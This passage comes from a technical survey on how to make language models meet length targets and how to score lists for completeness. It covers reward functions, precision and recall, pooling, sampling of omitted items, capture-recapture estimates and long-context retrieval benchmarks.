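Retrying is less reliable when the target is exact. Xie and Lee let GPT-4.1 revise its MT-Bench-LI answers up to 15 times. When it could see its earlier attempts, it reached the exact length in 67% of cases, after about eight rounds on average. The quality rating was 5.78, higher than for the countdown or a plain request. The reasoning model o4-mini reached the exact length in 87% of cases, in about two rounds.

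*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of repeated revision, analyzes 5,272 runs that had exact word targets and ended without a successful answer. Of these, 650 were on commercial models. These counts don't give a failure rate, but software that retries clearly needs a limit on attempts and a plan for answers that still fail.

### Training a model to judge length

Training can teach a model to keep track of length itself, so that nobody has to supply the count later. In an early example, *Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2024) fine-tuned small models on texts with markers at regular intervals, each giving the number of words left. The trained model writes the markers itself, and the software hides them from the reader. For 130-word news summaries, the average error was one word, compared with seven for a model trained with the target in its prompt but no markers. No target was longer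 than 130 words.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, did without markers and trained on targets from 10 to 4,000 words. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a request and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, is

$$R=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|\text{output}-\text{target}|}{\text{target}}\right)$$

For a target of 100 words, answers of 80 and 120 words both receive a reward of 0.8, and answers of 200 words or more receive 0. Unlike LIFEBench's Length Score, this reward does not encourage overshooting the target.

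The reward can reinforce bad answers, because training compares each answer only with the others in its group of four. If the target is 100 words and the four answers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 words, training reinforces the 40-word answer. LARFT therefore adds a second task, in which the model counts the words in its own answers. A program supplies the correct count, so even a very bad answer becomes a correct example for counting. The counting task has the most weight at the start of training and fades to zero by the end.

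Four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families improved by an average of 20.92 points over three length tests. That average mixes units. Two of the tests use scores out of 100, and the third measures the average error in words, so a fall of one word counts as one point. The results on LIFEBench, without its longest targets, are easier to interpret:

| Model | Untrained | Length reward only | LARFT |
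|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

The training lowered scores on four general tests by 1.45 points on average, but results varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost eight points on school mathematics problems and 4.5 on IFEval, while Qwen2.5-7B gained slightly on three of the four tests. The study's text gives the largest drop as 2.02 points, but its table contradicts this. Anyone training a model this way should test it again on the tasks it will perform.

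When Zhang, Du and colleagues trained models only on the counting task, the models' compliance with length targets hardly changed. Adding the length reward afterwards gave results 3.9 points better on average than the reward alone, and LARFT's combined training added another 3.0 points. Better counting apparently helps only when the model is also rewarded for meeting the target length.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the length of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from its activations. At the first token of the answer, LARFT's version gave the best predictions from about layer 10 onwards. At the last token, it again did best overall, and the information was available from layer 2. The researchers conclude that the model has internalized length. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every prompt stated a target length. A probe could read that target from the activations,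 and the target predicts the answer's length better when the model obeys it. Swapping activations, as in the work on countdown heads, would be a better test.

Training examples that only indirectly concern length may teach a model little about when to stop. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters wrote 253 descriptions that exceeded a 40-word maximum. In 233 of them, a sentence ended between 30 and 40 words, within the allowed range, but the model kept writing. Software could cut such texts at that point, although this might remove a word or fact that the request also required.

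### Predicting how much text is left

The Length Value Model, or LenVM, adds a second model that estimates how many tokens the answer still needs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained it on finished answers, which provide the labels for free: at token 60 of a 100-token answer, 40 tokens remain. Because answers range from a few tokens to tens of thousands, LenVM predicts a compressed value instead of the raw number. With $r$ tokens remaining, the value is

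$$v=-(1-\gamma^{\,r})$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below one. With $\gamma=0.997$, the value is about −0.03 when 10 tokens remain, −0.26 for 100 and −0.95 for 1,000.

At each step, the main model proposes its 15 most likely next tokens, and LenVM predicts how much text would follow each one. Suppose the target is 100 tokens and the model has written 60. If "Finally" would probably lead to 20 more tokens and "Another" to 45, the software picks "Another", since 45 is closer to the 40 that remain. To stay under a maximum, it picks the token with the shortest predicted continuation, and to reach a minimum, the longest. Unlike a check at the last sentence, this method can influence the content well before the end. It can also directly counter a model's habit of stopping early by passing over tokens that lead to an ending.

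In answers to math problems, words such as "wait" and "try" raised LenVM's estimate of the remaining length, while "therefore" and "clearly" lowered it. LenVM learns these patterns from the answers of particular models, so its estimates may be wrong for a model that writes differently.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on a version of LIFEBench that sets targets in tokens (32 to 1,024) instead of words. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact targets from 30.9 to 64.8. The best of nine commercial configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode, scored 53.2 without it. Token targets are unfamiliar to chat models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well Claude follows an ordinary request for 200 words.

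### Cost, access and quality

The same study ran several of the remedies on Qwen2.5-7B with identical requests, which makes it the most direct comparison available:

| Method | Calls to the model | Average deviation | Length Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Countdown | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Best of eight attempts | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| LenVM | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Sentence-end feedback | up to 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
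| Repeated revision | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
| Repeated revision with LenVM | 8 | 6% | 83.6 |

The last row suggests that the remedies work better together, since LenVM brings each draft closer to the target length and revision corrects the remaining error. The combination scored 73.8 with only two rounds of revision, higher than revision alone scored with eight.

The test put two of the methods at a disadvantage. The countdown assigns one number to each word, but a word can be several tokens, so a perfect countdown can still miss a token target. Its poor result here therefore doesn't contradict its success with word targets. Qwen2.5-7B may also be too weak to follow the countdown rules. For the feedback method, the researchers allowed at most eight stretches of writing, so a long answer received far fewer counts than in the original method, which inserts a count after every sentence.

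In practice, access often decides the matter. A customer of a commercial model can usually change the prompt and check the result, but cannot retrain the model or choose its tokens:

| Remedy | Access needed | Extra cost | Effect on quality | Lengths tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Prompt only | A number for every word | Lower ratings on chat requests | 1 to 8,192 words |
| Sentence-end feedback | Pausing and resuming the model | Delays when serving many users | Little change on summaries, some loss on open questions | 5 to 30 sentences, 100 to 400 words |
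| Check and retry | Prompt and a verifier | About 1.9 calls in the clinical task | Leaves style uncorrected | Up to 75 words in the clinical task |
| LARFT | The model's parameters | Training on eight high-end processors, then none | Up to eight points lost on mathematics | 10 to 4,000 words |
| LenVM | Token probabilities and a second model | 1.9 times the writing time | Tested on mathematics, with a gentler rule | 32 to 1,024 tokens |

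Writing with LenVM would take 4.6 times as long as normal if it ran at every token. The researchers cut this to 1.9 times by skipping the steps where the main model was nearly certain of its next token. Their quality tests used a version that only nudges the probabilities towards shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, 63% of its answers were correct at about 200 tokens, compared with 6% when a hard cap cut the answers off. Those tests don't measure how well a story or a report reads when LenVM forces an exact length.

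For a strict maximum, such as a 160-character product description, it is best to start by checking the length and retrying if the answer is too long. This works with any model, and the software can withhold an answer that still fails. The prompt should ask for somewhat less than the limit. For an exact number of words, up to a few hundred, a countdown is worth the extra tokens if the model will produce one, preferably after a draft written without it. For exactly three sentences, the model could number each sentence and a program could delete the numbers, which takes only three markers instead of one for every word.

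The evidence is weakest for very long texts. Of these remedies, only the countdown has results at 8,192 words, and those results measure length but not quality. The tests of feedback, LARFT and LenVM all stop at 4,000 words or fewer.

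## How should a list be checked and scored for completeness?

Testers can check a length limit against the number in the request, but a request for a complete list doesn't include a reference list to check against. If testers already have one, scoring takes only simple arithmetic, although the usual scores can rank the same answers differently. If they don't, they have to build one or estimate how many matching items the answer missed.

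### Four scores for one answer

Let $A$ be the set of items in an answer and $T$ the set of true matches, so that $|A\cap T|$ is the number of matches the answer found. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, a study of how fully models list the security flaws in a file of code, used these scores among others:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap T|}{|A|}\qquad\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap T|}{|T|}$$

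$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\qquad\qquad\text{exact set match}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model has to name every month with 31 days and answers "January, March, May, June, July and December". Five of its six items are right, so its precision is 5/6, or 83%. It found five of the seven matches, so its recall is 5/7, or 71%. Its F1 is 77%, and its exact set match is zero. Other answers to the same request score as follows:

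| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven months | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Six of the seven, without October | 100% | 86% | 92% | No |
| Five of the seven, plus June | 83% | 71% | 77% | No |
| All twelve months | 58% | 100% | 74% | No |

F1 combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two. If the full list has 100 items and an answer gives only one item, which is correct, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%. The plain average of these is 50.5%, but F1 is about 2%.

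All four scores treat the answer as a set, which ignores order and repetition. An answer that names October twice and omits December has seven entries but only six distinct items, so counting the entries would not reveal the omission. When a request has no matches, recall is zero divided by zero, but exact set match still works because only an empty list is right.

Recall over several requests depends on the averaging method. If a model finds both matches for one request and 50 of 100 for another, its average recall per request is 75%, but its recall over all 102 matches is 51%.

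### Why good recall can mean few complete lists

Small error rates compound over a list. If a model finds each of 20 matches independently with 95% probability, its expected recall is 95%, but its chance of finding them all is only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. To return the full list 95% of the time, it would have to find each match with 99.7% probability.

A test should report both average recall and the share of complete lists, because misses are not independent and the second figure can't be calculated from the first. In Pushkar and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B had a recall of 62% on C files with three flaws each. If its misses had been independent, it would have produced a complete list for 24% of the files, but it got the exact set in 34%. With nine flaws per file, its recall was 46%, and it got the exact set in 5% of files instead of the 0.1% that independence predicts. Some files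 were evidently much easier than others.

The best score depends on how the list will be used. A lawyer who has to hand over every relevant email mainly needs high recall, because a colleague can discard an irrelevant email but cannot notice a missing one. A company that automatically cancels every contract on a list needs high precision. Exact set match suits lists that software uses in full without human review. F1 is convenient for ranking systems, but it weights wrong and missed items about equally, which few users would do.

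Exact set match also stops being informative when lists are long or hard to complete. On the C files with nine flaws, the five models Pushkar and colleagues tested had recalls from 15% to 46%, but their exact-match scores were all between 2% and 5%.

The score for a product that works in several steps should cover all of them together. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticize how lawyers measure searches for documents they must disclose in a lawsuit. In their example, a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, a software tool finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognize 75% of what remains. The overall recall is $0.70\times0.80\times0.75$, or 42%, although a vendor could truthfully advertise 80%. The same arithmetic applies to a chat assistant that answers from search results, since the model cannot list a match that the search never returned.

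Perfect recall may also be impossible when deciding what belongs on the list takes judgment. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert classified a whole collection and was scored against a second expert's decisions, the first would get about 65% on both recall and precision. Experts can easily disagree about which emails are relevant to a dispute, but not about which months have 31 days.

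### Every instance or every variety

Recall counts all matches equally, whether or not they resemble one another. In *Two Kinds of Recall*, Goldberg (2023) argued that this hides a weakness of language models. Models are good at what he calls d-recall (for diversity), which is recognizing one kind of fact in many different wordings. They are less reliable at e-recall (for exhaustiveness), which is finding every instance once the wording is known, as a request for "all" requires.

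Goldberg tested a popular question-answering model, a version of RoBERTa-large trained to mark the answer in a passage or report that there is none. To show its strength, he asked it "which molecule relates to pain?" for each of 380 sentences from medical papers. It marked an answer in 98 of them, mostly correctly, though the sentences expressed the connection between the molecule and pain in very different ways.

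One test of exhaustiveness used a program that searches for grammatical patterns to collect 5,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a named person "was educated at" some place. A model was then asked "Who was educated?" about each sentence. It found no answer in 611 of them (12%), including "Evans was educated at Haverford College." Rewording the question left hundreds or thousands of sentences without an answer. The model also found no answer in 721 of 3,654 medical sentences stating that a disease "was treated with" a chemical.

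He also gave the first 100 Wikipedia sentences to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. It failed on two, naming the school instead of the person. That error rate is far lower, but it would still leave most lists of 100 matches incomplete if the misses were independent. Both models are now very old, but the test is still useful because it showed them one sentence at a time. They could not lose their place or stop early, so the errors came from failing to recognize a match.

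Three reviewers for ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing, gave the paper low scores, and Goldberg published their reviews with his replies. Their main objections were these:

- **No usable definition.** A reviewer complained that the two kinds of recall were not clearly defined measures, and another had no idea how to build a benchmark from them. Goldberg replied that a fixed definition would tie readers to one solution, that each task needs its own, and that he did not have the answer.
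- **Anecdotal evidence.** The counts came from a few patterns, without human labels, and a reviewer asked whether the conclusion would stand if the model had missed 200 sentences, or 20. Goldberg answered that the exact number has no bearing on whether the failure exists.
- **An unfair test.** The model had learned from whole passages, not single sentences, and it saw only sentences that the pattern search had already found. Goldberg said he was not holding a contest between methods, and that a robust model should cope with a sentence that contains the answer.
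- **An adjustable threshold.** A reviewer suggested making the model less ready to report "no answer". Goldberg agreed that this would reduce the misses but said it would ruin precision on more varied text. He gave no figures for this.

Goldberg has the better argument about whether the problem exists. A model that can't find who was educated in the sentence about Evans has missed something, however often this happens. The reviewers were right that nobody can track progress on a quantity without defining it, but defining it is not hard if the testers sort the reference list by wording.

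Suppose 30 contracts expire in June. In 24 of them a standard clause gives the date, and the other six each phrase it differently. One model finds all 24 standard contracts and none of the others. A second model finds 18 of the standard ones and all six unusual ones. Both have a recall of 80%, but on the standard contracts alone, the first model's recall is 100% and the second's is 75%. An ordinary text search would find the six contracts that the second model missed, but finding the six that the first model missed requires a better reading of unusual language.

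### Planting known items

When no reference list exists, testers can create a partial one by hiding known items in the material. Pushkar and colleagues started with real code files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. They asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which of 25 common types of flaw each file could plausibly contain, then had it rewrite the file to include one, three, five or nine of them. The models under test had to name every type of flaw present. Because the researchers controlled the number of flaws, they could measure how recall changed with that number.

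This works only if the planted items are there. If Qwen2.5-32B failed to insert a flaw, a model that correctly left it out of its list would lose recall. Real code probably also has flaws of its own, and a model that reports one would lose precision. Yet most of the precision scores in the study are exactly 100%, which is surprising. One model's scores for Python also match its scores for C to the last decimal, which is almost certainly a copying error.

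Planted items may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A contract that a tester writes in five minutes will probably state its expiry date more plainly than a real one. Finding every planted item proves little if there are only a few. A model with a true recall of 55% would find all of five planted contracts about once in 20 tries. Finding all of 50 is stronger evidence, because a model would need a true recall of about 94% to have the same chance of doing so.

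### Pooling the answers of several systems

Another approach, called pooling, is to collect the answers of many systems, have people judge every item, and use the confirmed matches as the reference list. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) credits the idea to Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen. Pooling became the standard method of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

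The TREC-8 collection of 1999 has about 525,000 documents, mostly news articles and government publications, and 50 search topics. The organizers had assessors judge the top 100 results for each topic from 71 sets of search results, which came to 86,830 distinct topic-document pairs. That is about 1,700 documents per topic, or a third of one percent of the collection. The organizers count unjudged documents as irrelevant when scoring a system.

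A reference list built from pooled results could be unfair to later systems that find relevant documents nobody had looked at. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested this in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, using five new sets of results, three of them from neural models, and 52 old sets that had not contributed to the pool. Assessors judged another 3,842 documents and found 158 relevant ones, with none for 18 topics. Adding these to the reference list barely changed the ranking of 134 sets of results.

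The pool was therefore good enough to compare systems. Measuring completeness is harder, because a match that every system missed is also missing from the reference list. If a model finds 36 of the 40 matches in a pool, its recall appears to be 90%, but if ten more matches exist that no system found, its true recall is 72%.

Voorhees and colleagues attribute the quality of the TREC-8 pool to its depth and to the variety of the searches, especially those involving manual intervention. They also describe a check in which testers remove the matches that only one participant found, then score that participant again. A large drop suggests that the pool would score a new participant unfairly. For chat models, five answers from one model family would probably make a poor pool, since the models may miss the same items. A keyword search and an hour of a specialist's time would add more. Even then,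 Voorhees and colleagues warn, pooling becomes unreliable for very large collections unless the judging budget grows with them.

### Sampling what the answer left out

If the matches must come from a fixed collection, testers can draw a random sample of the items the model left out and count the matches in it. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, a paper about software-assisted document searches, give the name elusion to the share of matches among the documents left behind:

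$$\text{elusion}=\frac{\text{missed matches}}{\text{all items left out}}$$

Suppose a model selects 500 of 10,000 emails, and a check shows that 400 are relevant. Reviewers then read 400 of the 9,500 emails it left out and find four relevant ones. The estimated elusion is 1%, which suggests 95 missed matches and a recall of $400/(400+95)$, or 81%.

Recall can be very poor even when elusion is only 1%. If only 50 of the selected emails had been relevant, with the same 95 missed matches, recall would have been 34%.

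The estimate is also imprecise. Finding four missed matches in a sample of 400 is compatible with a total of about 26 to 241, so recall in this example could be anywhere from 62% to 94%. Grossman and Cormack find the same problem with the samples of 385 documents that lawyers often use. For recall, the margin of error of such a sample is several times larger than the five percentage points it is supposed to have. They conclude that even a sample of 2,400 documents can expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success. The method barely works for rare matches, because a random sample of practical size may well contain none.

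The people who judge the sample should not know which items the model selected. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could answer only when the questioner knew the answer. The selected items need checking too. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, a professional association for legal document searches, warns that sampling only the rejected documents can overestimate recall. In the example above, assuming all 500 selected emails were relevant would raise the estimate from 81% to 84%.

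A subtler bias arises when software repeats a search until its estimated recall reaches a target, because each new estimate is another chance to reach the target by luck. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a large collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half. If reviewers stop as soon as they have found five documents from a random sample of ten, they will on average have found only about 45% of the collection. An AI agent that keeps searching until a sample-based estimate reaches its target would also fall short on average.

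### Estimating the total from two runs

When a model lists items from memory, there is no source collection to sample, but comparing two separate runs can still give an estimate of how many items are missing. The method comes from ecology, where biologists estimate a fish population by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them appear in the next. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, applied it to two people searching the same literature.

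Suppose one run lists 40 correct items, another lists 35, and 28 appear in both. The second run found 28 of the first run's 40 items, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all matches, its 35 items are 70% of 50. In general,

$$N\approx\frac{N_A\,N_B}{N_{AB}}=\frac{40\times35}{28}=50,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers each run found and $N_{AB}$ is the number they share. Together the runs found $40+35-28=47$ different items, so about three are missing. An adjusted version by the statistician Chapman, which is meant for small counts, gives 49.9. Webster and Kemp consider such estimates often too low. For two searches that both look for everything, they estimate the number of missing items as

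$$\frac{(N_A-N_{AB}+1)(N_B-N_{AB}+1)}{N_{AB}}=\frac{13\times8}{28}\approx3.7,$$

with a standard deviation of 2.7. In a real medical review, one author had found 177 papers and another 265, with 171 in common. By their formula, about four papers were missing from the combined 271.

The estimate assumes that every match is equally easy to find and that the runs are independent. Suppose the true total is 70, but 20 of those items are so obscure that neither run could find them. The estimate would still be 50, so the runs would seem to have found 94% of the matches between them when they had found 67%. At worst, a model gives the same 40 items twice, and the formula returns a total of 40 even if many more matches exist.

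The result gives no sign of this. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a three-list version of the method by deleting entries from complete logs of AI agents' actions. When each log lost entries at random, the method's 95% interval included the true total 95% of the time. When losses were made a fifth more likely for actions that one of the three logs could never record, the interval included the true total only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider.

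Wrong items cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Two runs rarely invent the same false item, so false items lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. With five false items in each list, the estimate in the example would rise from 50 to 64. *["Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization]* is one of several works that describe this effect. Ecologists see the same effect when misread genetic samples create "ghost" animals.

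 Nobody ever catches a ghost again, as the same 2026 paper points out, so testers should remove false items before they compare the lists.

The estimate is most useful as a rough minimum. Two runs of one model with the same prompt are likely to miss the same items, so pairing different models, or a model and a keyword search, is better. If many matches are missing even by a favorable estimate, the list is not ready to use.

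### Matching items in different words

Every method so far requires deciding whether two items are the same. A program can do this for contract numbers by comparing the text, but names and descriptions are harder. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about which European film directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. The reference list includes Federico Fellini, Ryszard Bolesławski, Ingmar Bergman and Jean-Luc Godard.

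The answer calls Fellini "Il Maestro" and spells the second name "Richard Boleslavsky", so a word search would miss both. It would also wrongly count Bergman and Godard as found, because the answer mentions "Bergman Jr.", a different person, and names Godard only as an influence on someone else.

LongRecall, the scoring method that Ardestani and colleagues propose, works in three stages:

1. It splits the answer into separate facts and replaces pronouns with names, so that each fact makes sense alone.
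2. For each item on the reference list, it picks out the few facts that might match, first by shared wording and later, if necessary, by similar meaning.
3. It asks a language model whether those facts really state the reference item. If none does, the item counts as missed.

The researchers compared this method with word matching and with a judge model that received both full lists in one prompt. The F1 scores below measure how well each method recognized true matches, not how complete the answers were. QAMPARI and RoMQA contain questions whose answers are lists, and ExpertQA contains paragraphs written by specialists.

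| Scoring method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| One prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The two Gemini rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same model. With a single prompt, only 36% of the matches Gemini reported on QAMPARI were correct. It often matched a reference item to itself instead of to anything in the answer, which makes an incomplete answer look complete. Checking one item at a time prevented most of these errors.

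LongRecall is much weaker on specialists' paragraphs. With Qwen2.5-32B, it found only 44% of the true matches in ExpertQA, so it would score a thorough answer as missing many items. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, labeled the "true" matches used for all these figures. Its labels agreed well with human judgments on small samples, but the researchers made those judgments themselves.

Where people and models disagreed, the people were usually more lenient. In one case, they accepted a description of the town of Pittston that left out its county, and the models rejected it. Neither judgment is wrong, but the choice changes the recall, so testers should decide how much detail a match needs before scoring. When items have identifiers, requesting those is simpler and avoids the problem. In one of Theodoro's settings, matching log entries by what they described instead of by an exact identifier cut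 the share of correct intervals from 95% to 40%.

### Why judge models overlook omissions

Without a reference list, asking a judge model whether an answer is missing anything may be unreliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on medical notes that AI systems wrote from recorded consultations. Nearly all the judges could check what a note contained, but they did little better than chance at detecting what it omitted, even when given the transcript. The suggested reason is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. If so, rewording the question or polling several judges should not help much, but giving the judge something specific to look for should.

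*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested how small bans on wording affect answers. Models answered 40 questions that called for detailed explanations, with and without an extra rule such as "no commas" or a ban on the word "the". The rules don't restrict the content, yet across seven models, judges rated the answers written under them 14% to 48% less comprehensive.

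The measured loss depended on whether the judge scored the answers separately or side by side. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop in quality was 3.5% when GPT-4o-mini scored each answer separately and 23.4% when it saw the restricted and unrestricted answers together. For a ban on bullet points, separate scoring showed no loss, while side-by-side comparison showed a loss of 12.9%. A short answer can be accurate and well written, so a judge that hasn't seen the longer one has little basis for lowering its score.

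The two percentages aren't fully comparable because the separate score combines four qualities, while the side-by-side figure covers only comprehensiveness, where one would expect the loss. Seeing two answers together may also exaggerate the difference between them. But ten human evaluators, who also compared the answers in pairs without knowing which was which, put Llama's loss of comprehensiveness at 27%, so the 3.5% is almost certainly too low.

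The researchers also had GPT-4o extract the factual claims from unrestricted answers and look for each one in the restricted version. On average, only 49.8% appeared there. Some of the loss is probably ordinary variation, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in their claims. The results of the bullet-point ban suggest this too, since answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims.

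The models could have written fuller answers. When Llama first answered freely and then rewrote the text to obey the ban, its answers kept 96% of their original length, compared with 49% when it had to obey from the start. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 13%.

Testers often add formatting rules to make answers easier to score, but these rules can also shorten the answers. Telling Qwen-2.5-7B to skip its conversational opening, for example, shortened its average answer from 448 words to 113. An instruction such as "return only the list" could conceivably make the list itself shorter, so it is worth running some requests without it.

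A judge model does better with narrower questions. A tester can give it the reference list and ask whether the answer includes January, then whether it includes March, and so on through December, rather than asking whether the list of months is complete. The judge then looks for one item at a time, and a program can add up the results.

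## How often do models miss matches in a text they are given, and why?

In 2024, leading models often failed to list every match when a text of a few pages contained ten or more matches. 2026 models do much better if the matches are easy to recognize and the text fits in the context window. They still miss many when the real matches are mixed in with near-misses, or when a collection is too large to read at once.

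### The 2024 experiment

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Are Not Good At Retrieval Without Enough Steps*, tested five models on two kinds of list. The first contained key-value pairs, each with a ten-digit key and a whole-number value. The model had to return every key with a given value, such as 0. The second described fictional students, one per line, and the model had to name everyone who had graduated from a given university. The matches were in random places, and the model was not told how many there were. Each setting had 200 lists, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every match and nothing else.

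The longest lists had about 10,000 tokens, far less than the models' context windows of around 128,000 or more. These are the percentages of fully correct answers for two of the models:

| Matches | 100 pairs, GPT-4o | 100 pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o | 1,000 pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 students, GPT-4o | 100 students, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
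| 5 | 98 | 82 | 45 | 66 | 65 | 36 |
| 10 | 85 | 48 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 50 | 35 | 0 | 2 | – | – |

Some decline is inevitable as the number of matches grows, because small error rates compound. If GPT-4o had found each match independently and equally often, its 98% for five matches among 100 pairs would imply about 92% for 20, since $0.98^4\approx0.92$, but it scored 50%. With students, its 65% for five matches would imply 42% for ten, but it scored zero. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same calculation gives 45% for 20 matches among 100 pairs, and it scored 35%. Compounding therefore explains much of Gemini's decline but little of GPT-4o's, which seems to have found each match less often when there were more of them.

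Yu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by whether they only missed matches, only added wrong items, or did both. GPT-4o mainly missed matches on shorter lists, but on the longest ones it also returned keys that didn't match. With 20 matches among 100 pairs, 40% of its answers only missed matches, 5% only added wrong keys and 5% did both. With ten matching students, 75% only missed matches and 25% did both. With 20 matches among 1,000 pairs, 83% had both kinds of error.

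Some of the failures may have had little to do with overlooking matches. GPT-4o scored only 60% when one of 1,000 key-value pairs matched. Most of its errors there were omissions, and with only one match to find, an omission means an empty answer. Yet when asked for one key with a given value, instead of all such keys, it scored 100% even with 3,000 pairs. DeepSeek-V2.5 apparently returned nothing for any list of 1,000 pairs with one match.

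### Newer models on similar tests

By mid-2026, models could nearly always find a single planted item in a long text, as *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) notes, but they still did much worse as the number of items grew. The closest recent equivalent to the 2024 experiment is the "Parents" task in GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark. The model is given a long list of links between nodes and has to name every node that links to a given one.

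Claude Mythos 5 scored an F1 of 97.5 on this task with inputs of up to a million tokens, according to Agentpedia, a blog reporting on Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Those inputs are far longer than any in the 2024 experiment. Unlike exact set match, F1 gives partial credit for incomplete lists, so the share of complete lists could be much lower. On a harder task that requires following links over several steps, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with up to a million.

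In another common test, MRCR, a model must reproduce one of several similar texts from a long conversation, such as the third poem about a given subject. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) reports scores of 100 for Claude Opus 5, 92.4 for GPT-5.5 and 72.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports much lower scores for slightly older models with eight similar texts in nearly a million tokens: 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. MRCR tests whether a model can tell matches apart, but the model returns only one of them, so even a perfect score doesn't show that it would list them all.

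Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, isolated the effect of asking for all matches instead of any one match. They gave models random word lists of about 128,000 tokens, in which exactly one run of five words met a set of conditions, such as containing certain letters. The model had to return any such run in one version and all such runs in the other, though the right answer was the same in both.

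Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 93% to 59% with a high reasoning setting and from 91% to 20% with a low one. GPT-5.4 fell from 95% to 93%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 lists. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 87% to 99%, but only because it had refused to answer some requests in the first version. Only Gemini and MiniMax 2.7 lost more than three points in the table by Jain and Velingker, who nevertheless write that most models lost a lot of accuracy.

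Near-misses lowered scores far more. When Jain and Velingker changed some of the words so that each met one condition but not the others, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99% to 7%, GPT-5.4 from 93% to 5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59% to 1%. Real requests often have the same difficulty, since a search for contracts that expire in June, for example, will turn up many that mention June for some other reason.

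These scores partly reflect how much the models were allowed to write. The most common cause of failure was an output limit of 16,000 tokens, which included the reasoning. In another task from the same study, finding five consecutive words in alphabetical order, GPT-5.4's score rose from 62% to 92% when the limit was raised to 128,000 tokens. It then fell to 10% when the list had 60,000 short words instead of 26,000 longer ones, with the same number of tokens. The number of candidates to check can therefore matter more than the length of the text in tokens.

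Models also still struggle with aggregation tests, which require them to combine facts from across a text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's score on one such test, OOLONG-synth, fell from 0.718 on the shortest documents to 0.479 on the longest, but stayed near 0.95 on RULER, an older test that mostly involves finding planted facts. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), the best system answered 30.8% of the questions about coverage correctly. *MemLens* (2026) suggests that the difficulty lies in collecting the facts. Given only the relevant past conversations, GPT-5.4 correctly answered every question that combined three to eight of them, but no system did well when it had to find the conversations first. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so these results probably understate what models can do now.

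### Thousands of required words

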